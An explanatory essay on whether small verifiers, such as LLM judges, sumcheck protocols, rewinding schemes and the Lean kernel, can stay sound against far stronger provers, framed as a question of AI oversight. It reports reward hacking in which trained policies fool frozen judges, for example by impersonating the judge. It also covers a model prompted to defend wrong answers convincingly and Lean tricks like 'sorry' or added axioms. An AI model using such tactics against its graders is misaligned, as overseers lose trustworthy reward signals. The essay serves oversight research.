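# Can small verifiers withstand provers far stronger than themselves?

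## What would it mean for a small verifier to withstand a stronger prover?

A verifier accepts or rejects answers, and a prover produces them and benefits when the verifier accepts. Either may be a computer program, a person or an AI model. Theoretical computer scientists have studied such pairs since the 1980s, mainly through interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The subject became practical for AI when developers began using one language model to grade another's work and training the second model on those grades. The grader is often the weaker model, and nobody yet knows how much weaker it can be before its grades become useless.

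### A small model marks a larger one

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set up a small-scale version of this situation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a language model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rewarded attempts more likely to recur. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the reward comes from another model. Here that was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each problem and proposed solution and gave a verdict on the final answer. It did this eight times per solution, and the share of favourable verdicts became the reward.

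A language model that serves as a verifier is a *judge*. The model being trained is the *policy*, and it acts as a prover because the judge supplies its reward. The researchers never updated the judge during training, so it is a *frozen verifier*. They had trusted records of the correct answers, called *gold labels*, but used them only to measure results.

In the plain version of the experiment, with one policy and one judge, the policy's accuracy on unseen problems, measured against gold labels, peaked at about 73% and then declined while its reward kept rising. This is *reward hacking*, because the policy raised the score it got from the verifier without doing the task better. Thirty per cent of the way through training, the policy was impersonating the judge or another participant in about 90% of its solutions. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

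A wrong answer need not look so strange to fool a verifier. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a policy of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, and the usual measure of its size) on school arithmetic against a frozen judge of 7 billion. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task was to find the total. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

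### Soundness against whom?

A good verifier needs *completeness*, which means that it accepts correct answers from an honest prover, and *soundness*, which means that it rejects wrong answers from any prover in a stated class. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

The most important words here are "in a stated class". *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) repeats the textbook definition, under which a verifier is sound if no prover at all can trick it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that cryptographers already loosen this by distinguishing protocols that hold against provers with unlimited computing power from those that hold only against provers with realistic running times. For language models, Kirchner, Chen and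 colleagues (2024) narrowed the class further in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, an OpenAI experiment that varied the ratio of verifier size to prover size. They asked for soundness only against provers from the same model family as the honest one. Even that was too much to require of a neural network, so in practice they settled for a low false-positive rate on wrong answers that a prover had found with limited optimisation.

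The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. For a verifier V and a prover P,

FPR(V, P) = Pr[V accepts | P's answer is wrong].

A verifier's false-positive rate depends on the prover, so it has to be stated for a particular P. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models mark one another's solutions. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, had a false-positive rate of 32% on wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% on those written by the more capable Qwen3-32B. Nobody had trained either author to deceive the verifier, which was larger than both. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, whereas strong ones tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Qwen3-32B also belongs to the same model family as the verifier, so this one comparison cannot separate the effect of skill from that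 of shared family, but Zhou and colleagues found that nearly every verifier they tried rejected fewer wrong solutions as the author became more capable.

Soundness, then, concerns the worst case over a class. Let S be a limit on the prover's strength and B a limit on its *optimisation pressure*, meaning the effort it spends searching for outputs that this verifier accepts. Write

ε(S, B) = the highest FPR(V, P) that any prover within those limits can reach.

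A claim that V is sound is incomplete without S, B and a tolerable ε. ε cannot fall as S and B grow, because the larger class of provers includes every prover in the smaller one.

Given enough attempts, a prover can get a wrong answer past a verifier that rarely accepts one. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of a prover's wrong answers, and the prover can submit new ones until one passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and above 99% for 500. Training the prover against the verifier gets wrong answers accepted more often than independent resampling does, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever passed before. A kind of wrong answer that a verifier accepts repeatedly is a *blind spot*, and a policy that has found one can return to it.

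### Why ordinary accuracy is a different quantity

Most published figures for judges measure how often the judge agrees with gold labels on answers that nobody optimised to fool it. These figures can mislead. If a prover solves 90% of its problems, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time, even though its false-positive rate is 100%.

Reporting the false-positive rate itself on a fixed collection of answers fixes that problem but leaves a deeper one. The rate applies to later answers only if they resemble the collection, and training a policy against the verifier changes the answers it receives. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes this point about safety margins that engineers calibrate on held-out trials, and adds that the field has no shared benchmark of how exploitable its verifiers are. The evidence for language models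 is similarly limited. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that almost all the error rates came from fixed sets of outputs. They suspected that such audits understate the problem, but knew of no direct measurement during training.

Wang's experiment supplies one, for small models. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 22% of the policy's wrong answers. By steps 101 to 150 it accepted 54%. The judge stayed the same, as did the acceptance threshold, which Wang had set at the start so that 80% of correct answers passed. The policy's accuracy on 200 unseen problems was 61% both at the start and at step 150, but the kind of wrong answer it wrote had changed. The 54% is probably a little high, since a hand check of accepted "wrong" answers found some that the answer-reading program had misread, but it would take a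 great many such errors to account for the whole increase.

### Four ways to be the stronger prover

People who write about weak verifiers and strong provers usually mean small and large models. The *size ratio* is the verifier's parameters or training compute divided by the prover's. It is popular because researchers can calculate it before an experiment starts and vary it over orders of magnitude.

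The *capability gap* is the difference in measured skill between prover and verifier, and it need not follow the size ratio. Wang's judge had 0.39 times as many parameters as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but it solved 58.5% of the test problems, compared with 61% for the policy. In the DeepMind experiment, the smaller judge started slightly ahead, solving about 67% of the validation problems, and the policy overtook it during training, so a gap can open while both sizes stay fixed. The gap also varies with the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that a frozen language-model verifier worked well on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions, but its verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection, because it lacked the knowledge to challenge what it read.

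A prover can also gain an advantage by searching for answers that this particular verifier accepts. Experimenters measure that search in samples drawn, training steps, or the statistical distance between the trained policy and the model it started from. After training, Wang's policy had the same number of parameters and solved about as many problems as before, but its wrong answers passed more than twice as often.

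Finally, a prover may have better information about how the verifier errs. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. A prover that knows this can exploit it without size, mathematical skill or search. A prover may also have access to the verifier's internal scores, which let it calculate which change to an answer would help most instead of guessing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes a weaker kind of information. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers before the smaller Haiku 4.5, which accepted 12 of 198 in one condition. In another, the prompt told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, and Haiku accepted 18 of 198. The difference could easily be chance. Both figures are low, but they describe two prompts and no training, so they correspond to a very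 small B.

An invented example shows how far these measures can disagree. Two provers face the same frozen judge, a model of 7 billion parameters.

| | Prover A | Prover B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 3 billion |
| Problems solved | 90% | 40% |
| Search against this judge | None | 5,000 training steps |
| Information about its errors | None | It seldom checks the final sum |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10% | 70% |

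Over 1,000 problems, A gives 100 wrong answers, of which 10 pass, and B gives 600, of which 420 pass. B is the more dangerous prover for this judge, even though A is much larger and more skilled. Someone who had tested only A would report that the judge withstands a model ten times its size. That is true of A as it stands, but it is almost no evidence about A after 5,000 training steps of its own. Testing only B would show what heavy search can do, but only for a prover that is poor at mathematics. The case that matters for oversight combines A's abilities with B's training, and neither column covers it.

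### The open problem

Suppose a verifier has kept its false-positive rate at or below ε against provers of strength up to S that used up to B resources trying to fool it. What would justify trusting it against a prover of strength far above S, which may also use more than B? Anil and colleagues had this problem in mind when they wrote that a protocol should "generalize upwards" to provers more capable than those in training.

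They also proposed a test: freeze the verifier and give the prover far more resources. In one of their tasks, the verifier had to determine the colour of a plus sign in a small image but could see only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After adversarial training, it still rejected almost every false claim, both when the researchers trained the prover further and when they optimised the prover's messages directly. That is encouraging, although looking at the right patch of the image settles the question, and few tasks of interest can be checked so easily. They acknowledge that the verifier might also accept wrong proofs that are merely hard to find, and a stronger prover might find them. A failed attack therefore gives no upper bound on ε(S, B), though a successful one gives a lower bound. Kirchner and colleagues concede that they know of no simple way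 to test a verifier against every deceptive prover, even within one model family.

It is hard to oversee advanced AI without this extrapolation. Kenton and colleagues consider it natural for developers to use a previous-generation model as judge while they train the next, in which case the verifier was tested before the prover existed. Human experts are in a similar position. They cannot read every passage of every long contract that a model drafts, to use an example from Chen and colleagues, and may one day be unable to evaluate some of the work at all. It is uncertain how well results about small judges carry over to people, because a judge and a prover from the same developer share much of their design and training data, and a person facing a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

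A small verifier may have an advantage because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that the finder must search a vast space of candidates while the checker examines only one, though *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that the advantage depends on the task. But this compares the work of finding an answer with the work of checking it correctly. It doesn't limit how many wrong answers an approximate checker will accept from a prover that is looking for them.

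Measuring ε requires gold labels. Researchers work on mathematics because it has them, but a developer who had them for the real task would train on them directly and would not need a judge. The tasks where oversight matters most lack these labels, so the developer sees the reward rise but cannot tell whether the work is improving or at which step to stop training.

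## Can a weak verifier be safe against a prover of unlimited power?

For some tasks, a weak verifier can be safe against a prover of unlimited power, and the argument is short enough to follow by hand. ε(S, B) is the highest false-positive rate when the prover's strength is limited to S and its search to B. Some carefully designed verifiers have a fixed upper bound on ε(S, B) that holds however large S and B are.

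### Checking a sum without adding it up

The standard example is *sumcheck*, a protocol that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990. With it, a verifier can check the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of inputs without computing that sum. Take the small polynomial

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₃

and do all arithmetic modulo 101, so that numbers wrap round to 0 after 100. Prover and verifier both know g, and the question is what g adds up to over the eight ways of setting its inputs to 0 or 1. The product x₁x₂ equals 1 in two of the eight cases and x₃ equals 1 in four, so the true sum is 6. Suppose that the prover claims 7.

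The verifier asks the prover to add up g over x₂ and x₃ only, leaving the first input as an unknown, X. An honest prover would send the line 2X + 2. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 4, which add up to the true total of 6 because setting X to 0 and 1 covers all eight cases. The cheater cannot send this line, since the verifier would see that the values do not add up to 7, so it has to send another, such as 3X + 2, whose values are 2 and 5. It cannot send a curve either, because the verifier knows that g has degree one in each input and rejects anything but a straight line.

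Now the verifier draws a random whole number from 0 to 100 and substitutes it for X. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and this also holds modulo 101 because 101 is prime. The lines 2X + 2 and 3X + 2 meet only at X = 0. If the verifier draws 0, which has a chance of 1 in 101, the cheater's line gives the true value there, and the cheater escapes by answering honestly from then on. After any other draw it has a new false claim to defend, with one unknown fewer. One such run might go like this:

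| Round | True line | Cheater's line | Verifier's draw | True value | Cheater's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 2 | 3X + 2 | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| 2 | 20X + 1 | 30X + 1 | 3 | 61 | 91 |
| 3 | X + 30 | 31X + 30 | 7 | 37 | 45 |

The cheater's line passes the test in every round, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to the number the cheater has to defend (7, then 32, then 91). After the third draw no unknown is left, so the verifier itself computes g(10, 3, 7) = 37. The cheater has committed to 45, so the verifier rejects. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, works through a smaller case in which the cheater also passes every intermediate test and only the final evaluation exposes it.

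The cheater has three opportunities to escape detection, each with a chance of at most 1/101, so its total chance is at most 3/101, or about 3%. For a polynomial with m inputs and degree d in each, over a number system F with |F| elements, the same reasoning gives a bound of m·d/|F|.

With three inputs, the verifier gains nothing, because adding up the eight numbers itself would be quicker. With 100 inputs, the sum has more than 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier still needs only 100 short rounds and one evaluation of g. If g has degree one in each input and the verifier works modulo a 128-bit prime instead of 101, a cheating prover's chance of success is below 1 in 10³⁶.

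Computing power does not help a cheating prover, because the bound doesn't depend on anything being hard to compute. An all-powerful prover knows every true line, can work out the best false one, and can choose almost freely where the two cross. But it must send its line before the verifier draws a random point, and even the best false line matches the true one at only one of the 101 points. So ε(S, B) stays at or below 3/101 however large S and B become.

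The guarantee does depend on the verifier, whose random draws must be unpredictable. A prover that could guess the next draw would make its false polynomial cross the true one at that point and fool the verifier every time. The verifier must also do its own small share of the arithmetic correctly, including the final evaluation of g.

### Repetition, and why it fails with a learned judge

An error of 3% per attempt is too high for most purposes, so the verifier usually runs the protocol several times with fresh random draws and accepts only if every run passes. Repetition reduces the error so quickly that textbook definitions, including the one MIT teaches, allow an error of one third in a single run. Twenty runs reduce that to (1/3)²⁰, or about 3 in 10 billion. Five runs of the sumcheck above reduce 3/101 to about 2 in 100 million. The chances can be multiplied because the bound on each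 run holds regardless of what the prover learned from earlier runs.

Asking a learned judge the same question twenty times can help much less than running a proof twenty times, because the judge can accept the same wrong answers each time. Suppose a judge accepts one third of a prover's wrong answers. If every wrong answer had a one-in-three chance of being accepted on each separate reading, twenty readings would help as much as twenty runs of a proof. But if the judge always accepts the same third and always rejects the rest, twenty readings leave the rate at one third. More generally, if the judge accepts a wrong answer x with probability p(x) on one reading, it accepts x on all of R independent readings with probability p(x)ᴿ, so repetition gives little protection where p(x) is close to 1. Such answers are the judge's blind spots, and training moves a policy towards them. In the DeepMind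 experiment, the judge read each solution eight times, and the policy still learned to fool it.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore requires that a model used as a checker in this kind of protocol have a known bound on its chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses. The structure of a task sometimes provides such a bound. For example, an organiser can test a conference schedule for conflicts by checking one of its J requirements at random, which catches a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. But this guarantee is weak. If a schedule violates only one of 50 requirements, it passes 20 random checks about two times in three. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 228 random checks, so checking all 50 requirements would be quicker.

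Sumcheck does better because it turns one false figure into an error at almost every point. The cheater's first line had to be wrong at 100 of the 101 points, so checking a single random point would nearly always expose it. This is why designers of proof systems work hard to rewrite computations as polynomials.

Repetition can also make a verifier reject true claims if it makes mistakes. In sumcheck, an honest prover passes every run, so extra runs never cause a true claim to be rejected. But a person checking a long argument may reject a sound step by accident. If that happens in 2% of checks, a true claim passes all 20 checks only 67% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proves bounds on the chances of accepting a false claim and of rejecting a true one. It gives an example in which five small random checks of a matrix product meet the targets for both errors, while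 multiplying the matrices with the same total effort does not. The figures for human effort in that example are assumed, not measured.

Most neural verifiers are trained to reduce average error rather than to meet a bound of this kind. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) distinguish a verifier's expected loss, its average error over a distribution of problems, from its worst-case loss, its error on the problem where it does worst. They want safety-critical systems to have low worst-case loss, but expected loss is by far the more common objective in machine learning. They also show that the correspondence Anil and colleagues found between the best strategies in their training game and valid proof systems no longer holds when the game's restrictions are relaxed, so a verifier can then play optimally without being sound.

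### How much a fast verifier can check

Sumcheck is useful for more than sums of polynomials. Adi Shamir used it to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. This result, written IP = PSPACE, is one of the best-known theorems in computer science. IP is the class of problems for which a powerful prover can convince a fast verifier through an interactive proof. A fast verifier runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

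The theorem covers problems that seem far too hard for a weak verifier. One example is deciding which player can force a win in a board game with a very large board and a limited number of moves. A computer can do this with modest memory by exploring one line of play at a time, but it may take longer than the age of the universe. A written winning strategy would be too long to help much, because it needs a reply to every possible sequence of opposing moves. A fast verifier can still become convinced of the answer by questioning a prover that knows it, and will almost certainly catch a prover that lies about it.

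In Shamir's protocol, even an honest prover may need exponentially more time than it took to find the answer, which rules out using the protocol to check an AI system. *Doubly efficient* proofs avoid this problem. In the protocol of Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum, which MIT builds from sumcheck alone, the honest prover's time is polynomial in the size of the computation. The verifier's time grows with the length of the input and the *depth* of the computation, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence. The verifier saves a lot of time when most steps can run in parallel and the computation has a regular layout, but saves none when nearly every step has to wait for the one before.

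A neural network is mostly parallel arithmetic, which makes it a natural candidate for this kind of proof. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, cite systems that prove what a network computed, for networks ranging from image classifiers to large language models. However, neural networks usually run on rounded numbers, whereas sumcheck needs exact ones. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, present a version for claims that a sum is approximately right. Its protection depends on the ratio of the verifier's tolerance to the prover's error, so it catches large errors more reliably than small ones.

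These systems prove that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. If the model misdiagnoses a patient, the proof is still valid, because it establishes only that the model gave that diagnosis. To check the diagnosis itself, someone would have to define what makes a diagnosis correct in a form that can be computed.

### Guarantees that a strong enough prover can break

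Sumcheck has *statistical soundness*, which holds against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power. Many practical protocols have only *computational soundness*, which holds against provers that run in polynomial time. Cryptographers call such a protocol an *argument* to distinguish it from a proof.

The weaker guarantee usually enters through a cryptographic hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Suppose the prover has a very long proof and the verifier wants to read only a few parts of it. The prover must not be able to write those parts after learning which ones the verifier will read, so it first sends a fingerprint of the whole proof. The verifier then names the parts it wants, and the prover reveals them along with enough data to show that they match the fingerprint. This works as long as the prover cannot find two different proofs with the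 same fingerprint. If it found such a pair, it could wait for the verifier's request and then reveal parts of whichever proof suited it. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but finding one takes an infeasible amount of computing.

Here ε(S, B) again depends on S. It is tiny up to some level of strength and may jump to 1 beyond it. That level can fall if someone, possibly an AI system, discovers a better algorithm. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, doubt that it is prudent to base AI oversight on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. They cite recent results, found by AI and still under review, that if correct would refute a widely used conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are and weaken the mathematics behind elliptic-curve cryptography. Even if those results don't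 survive review, a verifier that is safe only while a mathematical problem stays hard is an awkward choice for supervising a system that might become very good at mathematics.

Search also matters in the most commonly deployed form of these arguments. The prover calculates the "random" challenges from a hash of its own messages, so it doesn't need a live verifier. It can then try one false proof after another in private until it gets favourable challenges. Guan and colleagues compared a deployed system of this kind, which aims to make cheating take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, with an interactive version in which the verifier sees every attempt. They considered an error probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰, roughly one in a trillion, sufficient for the interactive version. Partly because of this lower requirement, the interactive version's prover ran about twice as fast.

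### When correctness depends on a person or a database

Sumcheck also assumes that the verifier has a full mathematical description of the computation. It can turn a logical "and" into a multiplication, but it cannot turn a lawyer's opinion of a contract clause into a polynomial. Theorists model such outside help as an *oracle*, a function that the prover and verifier can both query but cannot look inside. A proof system *relativises* if it works with every oracle, which Shamir's IP = PSPACE does not. Chen and colleagues cite the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

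Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that for some computations with an oracle, no protocol lets a verifier check the result with much less work than the computation itself. Chen and colleagues explain intuitively that if the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all.

Imagine a contract that is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve each of its 10,000 clauses, and one clause is bad. The prover claims that the lawyer would approve them all. A verifier that shows the lawyer 100 clauses at random will find the bad one 1% of the time. Questioning the prover doesn't improve these odds, because a cheating prover can run the honest prover's program and tell it that the lawyer approved the bad clause. Chiesa and colleagues use this strategy in proving a related result. Every message the cheater sends is then exactly what an honest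 prover would send if the lawyer did approve. The verifier can tell the difference only by asking the lawyer about that clause, and it doesn't know which clause to ask about.

Cheating this way takes no more computing power than proving honestly, so the impossibility also holds for computational soundness, which assumes a weaker prover. It arises because the verifier can ask the oracle only a small number of questions.

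The theorem concerns the worst case, though. It uses an oracle with random answers, so that one answer gives no information about any other, and a computation whose result a single answer can change. Real tasks may be easier to verify. One way to avoid the barrier is debate, which adds a second prover to argue the opposite case and assumes that one of the two is honest. In July 2026 Chen and colleagues published protocols that need only one prover but rely on assumptions about the task.

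The first assumption is that the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers cannot change the result. Here ε is a property of the task, not the false-positive rate from earlier. To get a false result accepted, the prover must lie about more than a fraction ε of the answers, and the probability that t random checks all miss the lies is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. If ε is 10%, 44 checks bring this probability below 1%, whether the computation uses a thousand answers or a billion.

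The difficulty is that some questions to the oracle may depend on earlier answers, so a prover could give correct answers to the wrong questions. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels, in which each question depends only on answers from lower levels. The prover first sends a short checksum of the questions and answers at each level, which restricts how it can change them later. It then proves, level by level, that the questions follow from the input and the answers from lower levels. The verifier itself must ask the oracle more questions as the number of levels and 1/ε increase. Two of their protocols for robust computations are statistically sound, and a faster one is computationally sound.

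They consider robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes can overturn isn't worth much. They also suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well against scattered mistakes but less well against a prover that concentrates its lies. Suppose nine lawyers read every clause of the contract. The computation now uses 90,000 answers, but the prover can still reverse the majority on the bad clause by falsifying only five. That is less than 0.01% of the answers, so random checks would almost certainly miss them. A survey of general opinion can easily be robust, but a contract with one ruinous clause or a program with one back door is not, and a deceptive prover could do the most harm in such cases.

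Their other assumption is that the oracle itself is a polynomial of low degree. The verifier then needs to query it only once, although this protocol is only computationally sound. Any database can be converted into such a polynomial, which matches the database at its original entries and also has values between them. But the verifier needs trustworthy access to those extra values, and calculating even one generally requires reading the whole database. The assumption is harder to satisfy for human judgment, since a lawyer has no way to judge a point partway between two clauses. Chen and colleagues present this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

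Chiesa and colleagues suggest a third approach, in which the oracle digitally signs every answer. The prover can collect the lawyer's signed approvals and give a short argument that it holds a valid signature for every clause, so the verifier never has to consult the lawyer again. This works for any computation and requires neither robustness nor a second prover. The verifier has to trust the signer, the secrecy of the signing key and some cryptography. The lawyer still has to read all 10,000 clauses once, so the approach suits cases where the verifier's time is scarce but the lawyer's is not.

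### Rewinding the prover

A developer that trains a model also controls the computer it runs on, so it can save the model's state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues used this to build a protocol in which the verifier saves the prover's state during the conversation, asks a question, then restores that state and asks a different one. The prover never sees the verifier's other questions, so it cannot adjust one lie to fit another, and its answers are as fixed as if it had written them all down beforehand.

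A hash fingerprint serves the same purpose as rewinding, but rewinding needs no cryptography, and the protocol is statistically sound for robust computations. In one run, the verifier accepts a false result with probability at most one third. If the verifier restores the prover to its initial state before each run and uses fresh randomness, R runs reduce this bound to 3⁻ᴿ.

The guarantee fails if the prover has storage outside the saved state. A model that answers only from its weights and the text in its context has no such storage, but an agent that can write to a file or send a message to another program does. The verifier would have to cut off or rewind those files and programs as well.

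Guan and colleagues tested the protocol using a small classifier of handwritten digits as the oracle. The classifier takes only six non-blank pixels of an image as input and identifies the correct digit for 59.4% of random selections. The computation runs the classifier on many such selections from the same image and accepts or rejects a proposed digit by majority vote. They ran this on 50 images and increased the number of selections from 256 to about 67 million.

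The verifier consulted the classifier a median of 74 to 80 times at every computation size. This number barely changed because it depends on the robustness of the computation, which stayed at about 0.3. For the largest computation, the verifier needed about 840,000 times fewer consultations than running the full computation would, with a calculated error of at most about one in a trillion.

The results for running time were weaker. Up to about 7 million selections, the verifier would have finished sooner by doing the computation itself. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as the direct computation, while the prover took about 60 times as long. This comparison understates the protocol's benefit when answers are slow to obtain, because the classifier's answers came from a table prepared in advance. If each answer required a run of a large model or an hour of an expert's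 time, the number of consultations would matter most, and the verifier would start saving time at much smaller sizes.

Guan and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. They selected images for which the computation was robust, so the results don't show how often real tasks are robust. They chose pixels at random, whereas an adversary might pick misleading ones. Their timings leave out saving and restoring the prover, but a large model's state takes time to copy, and the verifier restores it before every query. They also point out that a verifier could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many selections itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, but the experiment doesn't include such a computation. It shows that the number of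 oracle queries can stay flat as the computation grows, but it provides no evidence yet that rewinding helps with a task that needs a prover.

All these protocols also define the truth as whatever the oracle answers. If the classifier labels most selections from an image of a 5 as a 6, the protocol will certify a 6. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal work on debate and on single provers likewise defines correct answers by human judgments. The proofs also require the oracle to be a fixed function, whose answers don't depend on earlier questions. But people get tired, and a skilled prover might phrase a question to get the answer it wants, and the proofs don't protect against either problem.

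### Proof assistants

Mathematicians and programmers already use small verifiers that are safe against much stronger provers. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and Lean is the one AI developers use most often. Its core, the *kernel*, is small enough for an expert to read.

Someone first writes the theorem as a precise statement in Lean's language, and the prover, which may be a person or a language model, then supplies a proof. Lean has many automated tools that fill in details, but whatever mix of intuition and automation produced the proof, the result is a long formal object in which every step is explicit. The kernel checks that each step follows from Lean's logical rules, from the axioms in use or from results it has already accepted, and that the last step is the stated theorem. The check doesn't depend on where the idea came from or whether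 the prover was honest.

Unlike the verifier in an interactive proof, Lean's kernel sends the prover no questions and makes no random draws, so if its rules and code are correct, its false-positive rate is zero rather than small. But the prover has to write out the entire proof and the kernel has to read all of it, so Lean cannot offer the enormous reduction in checking work that sumcheck does. Its advantage is that checking a written proof takes no insight, however much insight it took to find.

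The user still has to trust the statement and the software, and the statement is usually the weaker point. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* mentions a method that turns an informal proof into formal steps for a proof assistant, and warns that the formal theorem may not match the original claim. The mismatch can be tiny. Suppose someone wants to know whether a − b can be negative, and writes the statement for natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The theorem that a − b is never negative is then true, and the kernel is right to accept its proof, although the claim is false for ordinary subtraction. A statement can also contain contradictory assumptions, such as a number that is both greater than 2 and less than 1. Anything follows from such assumptions, so a prover that notices the contradiction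 can prove the theorem without solving the real problem.

A prover can also exploit the software around the kernel. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof so that people can work on one part of an argument at a time. Lean gives a warning, not an error, when a file contains it. A training script that rewards a policy whenever Lean reports no errors would therefore reward it for leaving out the proof. A prover might also introduce a convenient axiom. Careful users catch both tricks by asking Lean to list every axiom on which a theorem depends. They can also run the finished proof through an independently written checker in case the kernel has a bug. These precautions matter most when the prover is a policy being trained.

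A small, exact verifier becomes more useful as the amount of work to check grows. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of them with Lean proofs. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's caution that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician can run the checker, look at the list of axioms and then concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions match the manuscript's claims. That takes expertise, but the statement is often far shorter than the proof. Without a Lean proof, somebody has to read the whole argument and find any mistake in it, even though the model that wrote it may be better at mathematics than they are.

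Many tasks have no formal statement. Hammond and Adam-Day give the example of a program whose specification is partly in ordinary language and partly in unstated knowledge of the world, and they assume that translating such a specification for standard verification tools is impractical or impossible. A language model could attempt the translation, but another verifier would then have to judge whether it was correct.

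## Must every learned verifier have errors that a strong enough optimiser will find?

Sumcheck and Lean withstand strong provers because somebody has defined a correct answer exactly. Where nobody has, developers rely on learned verifiers, such as language-model judges, whose behaviour comes from training. A common argument holds that any such verifier must eventually fail:

1. The space of possible outputs is vast.
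2. A learned verifier is wrong somewhere in that space.
3. Optimisation moves a prover's probability towards whatever the verifier accepts.
4. A stronger prover searches more of the space.

Therefore, a strong enough prover will find wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

Not every learned verifier has errors that a strong enough optimiser can exploit. A neural network that has learned to reject everything never accepts a wrong answer. A network can also learn an exact check. For example, a small recurrent network can learn to tell whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, and if its weights implement the right two-state rule, it is correct for strings of any length.

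The claim becomes plausible if the verifier must also accept most correct answers, and if the task has no formal specification. These conditions exclude the network that rejects everything and the one that checks exactly. The first condition matters because a learned verifier can often accept fewer wrong answers by rejecting more correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong mathematics answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, and a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The two pairs of figures come from different test sets, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it.

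*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves a trade-off for classifiers that decide which changes to an AI system to allow. If safe and unsafe changes have overlapping distributions, the classifier can accept at most a share C·δᵝ of safe changes, where δ is its risk of accepting an unsafe one and C and β are constants. As an illustration, if C = 1 and β = 0.5, a classifier with a risk of one in 10,000 can accept at most 1% of safe changes. A sound verification procedure is not subject to this limit, because it can accept some safe changes at zero risk. The theorem assumes the overlap, and whether right and wrong answers overlap in this way for a particular judge is an empirical question.

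### Existence, reachability and guidance

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 tokens. Developers can train and test a learned verifier on only tiny parts of this space. For a task without a specification, it would be surprising if the verifier judged all the other answers correctly. The size of the space is not a problem by itself, since Lean's kernel handles an equally vast space of candidate proofs.

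A wrong answer that the verifier would accept is harmless if no prover ever submits it. The risk therefore depends on whether such answers exist, whether a prover can find them, and whether partial success guides its search towards them.

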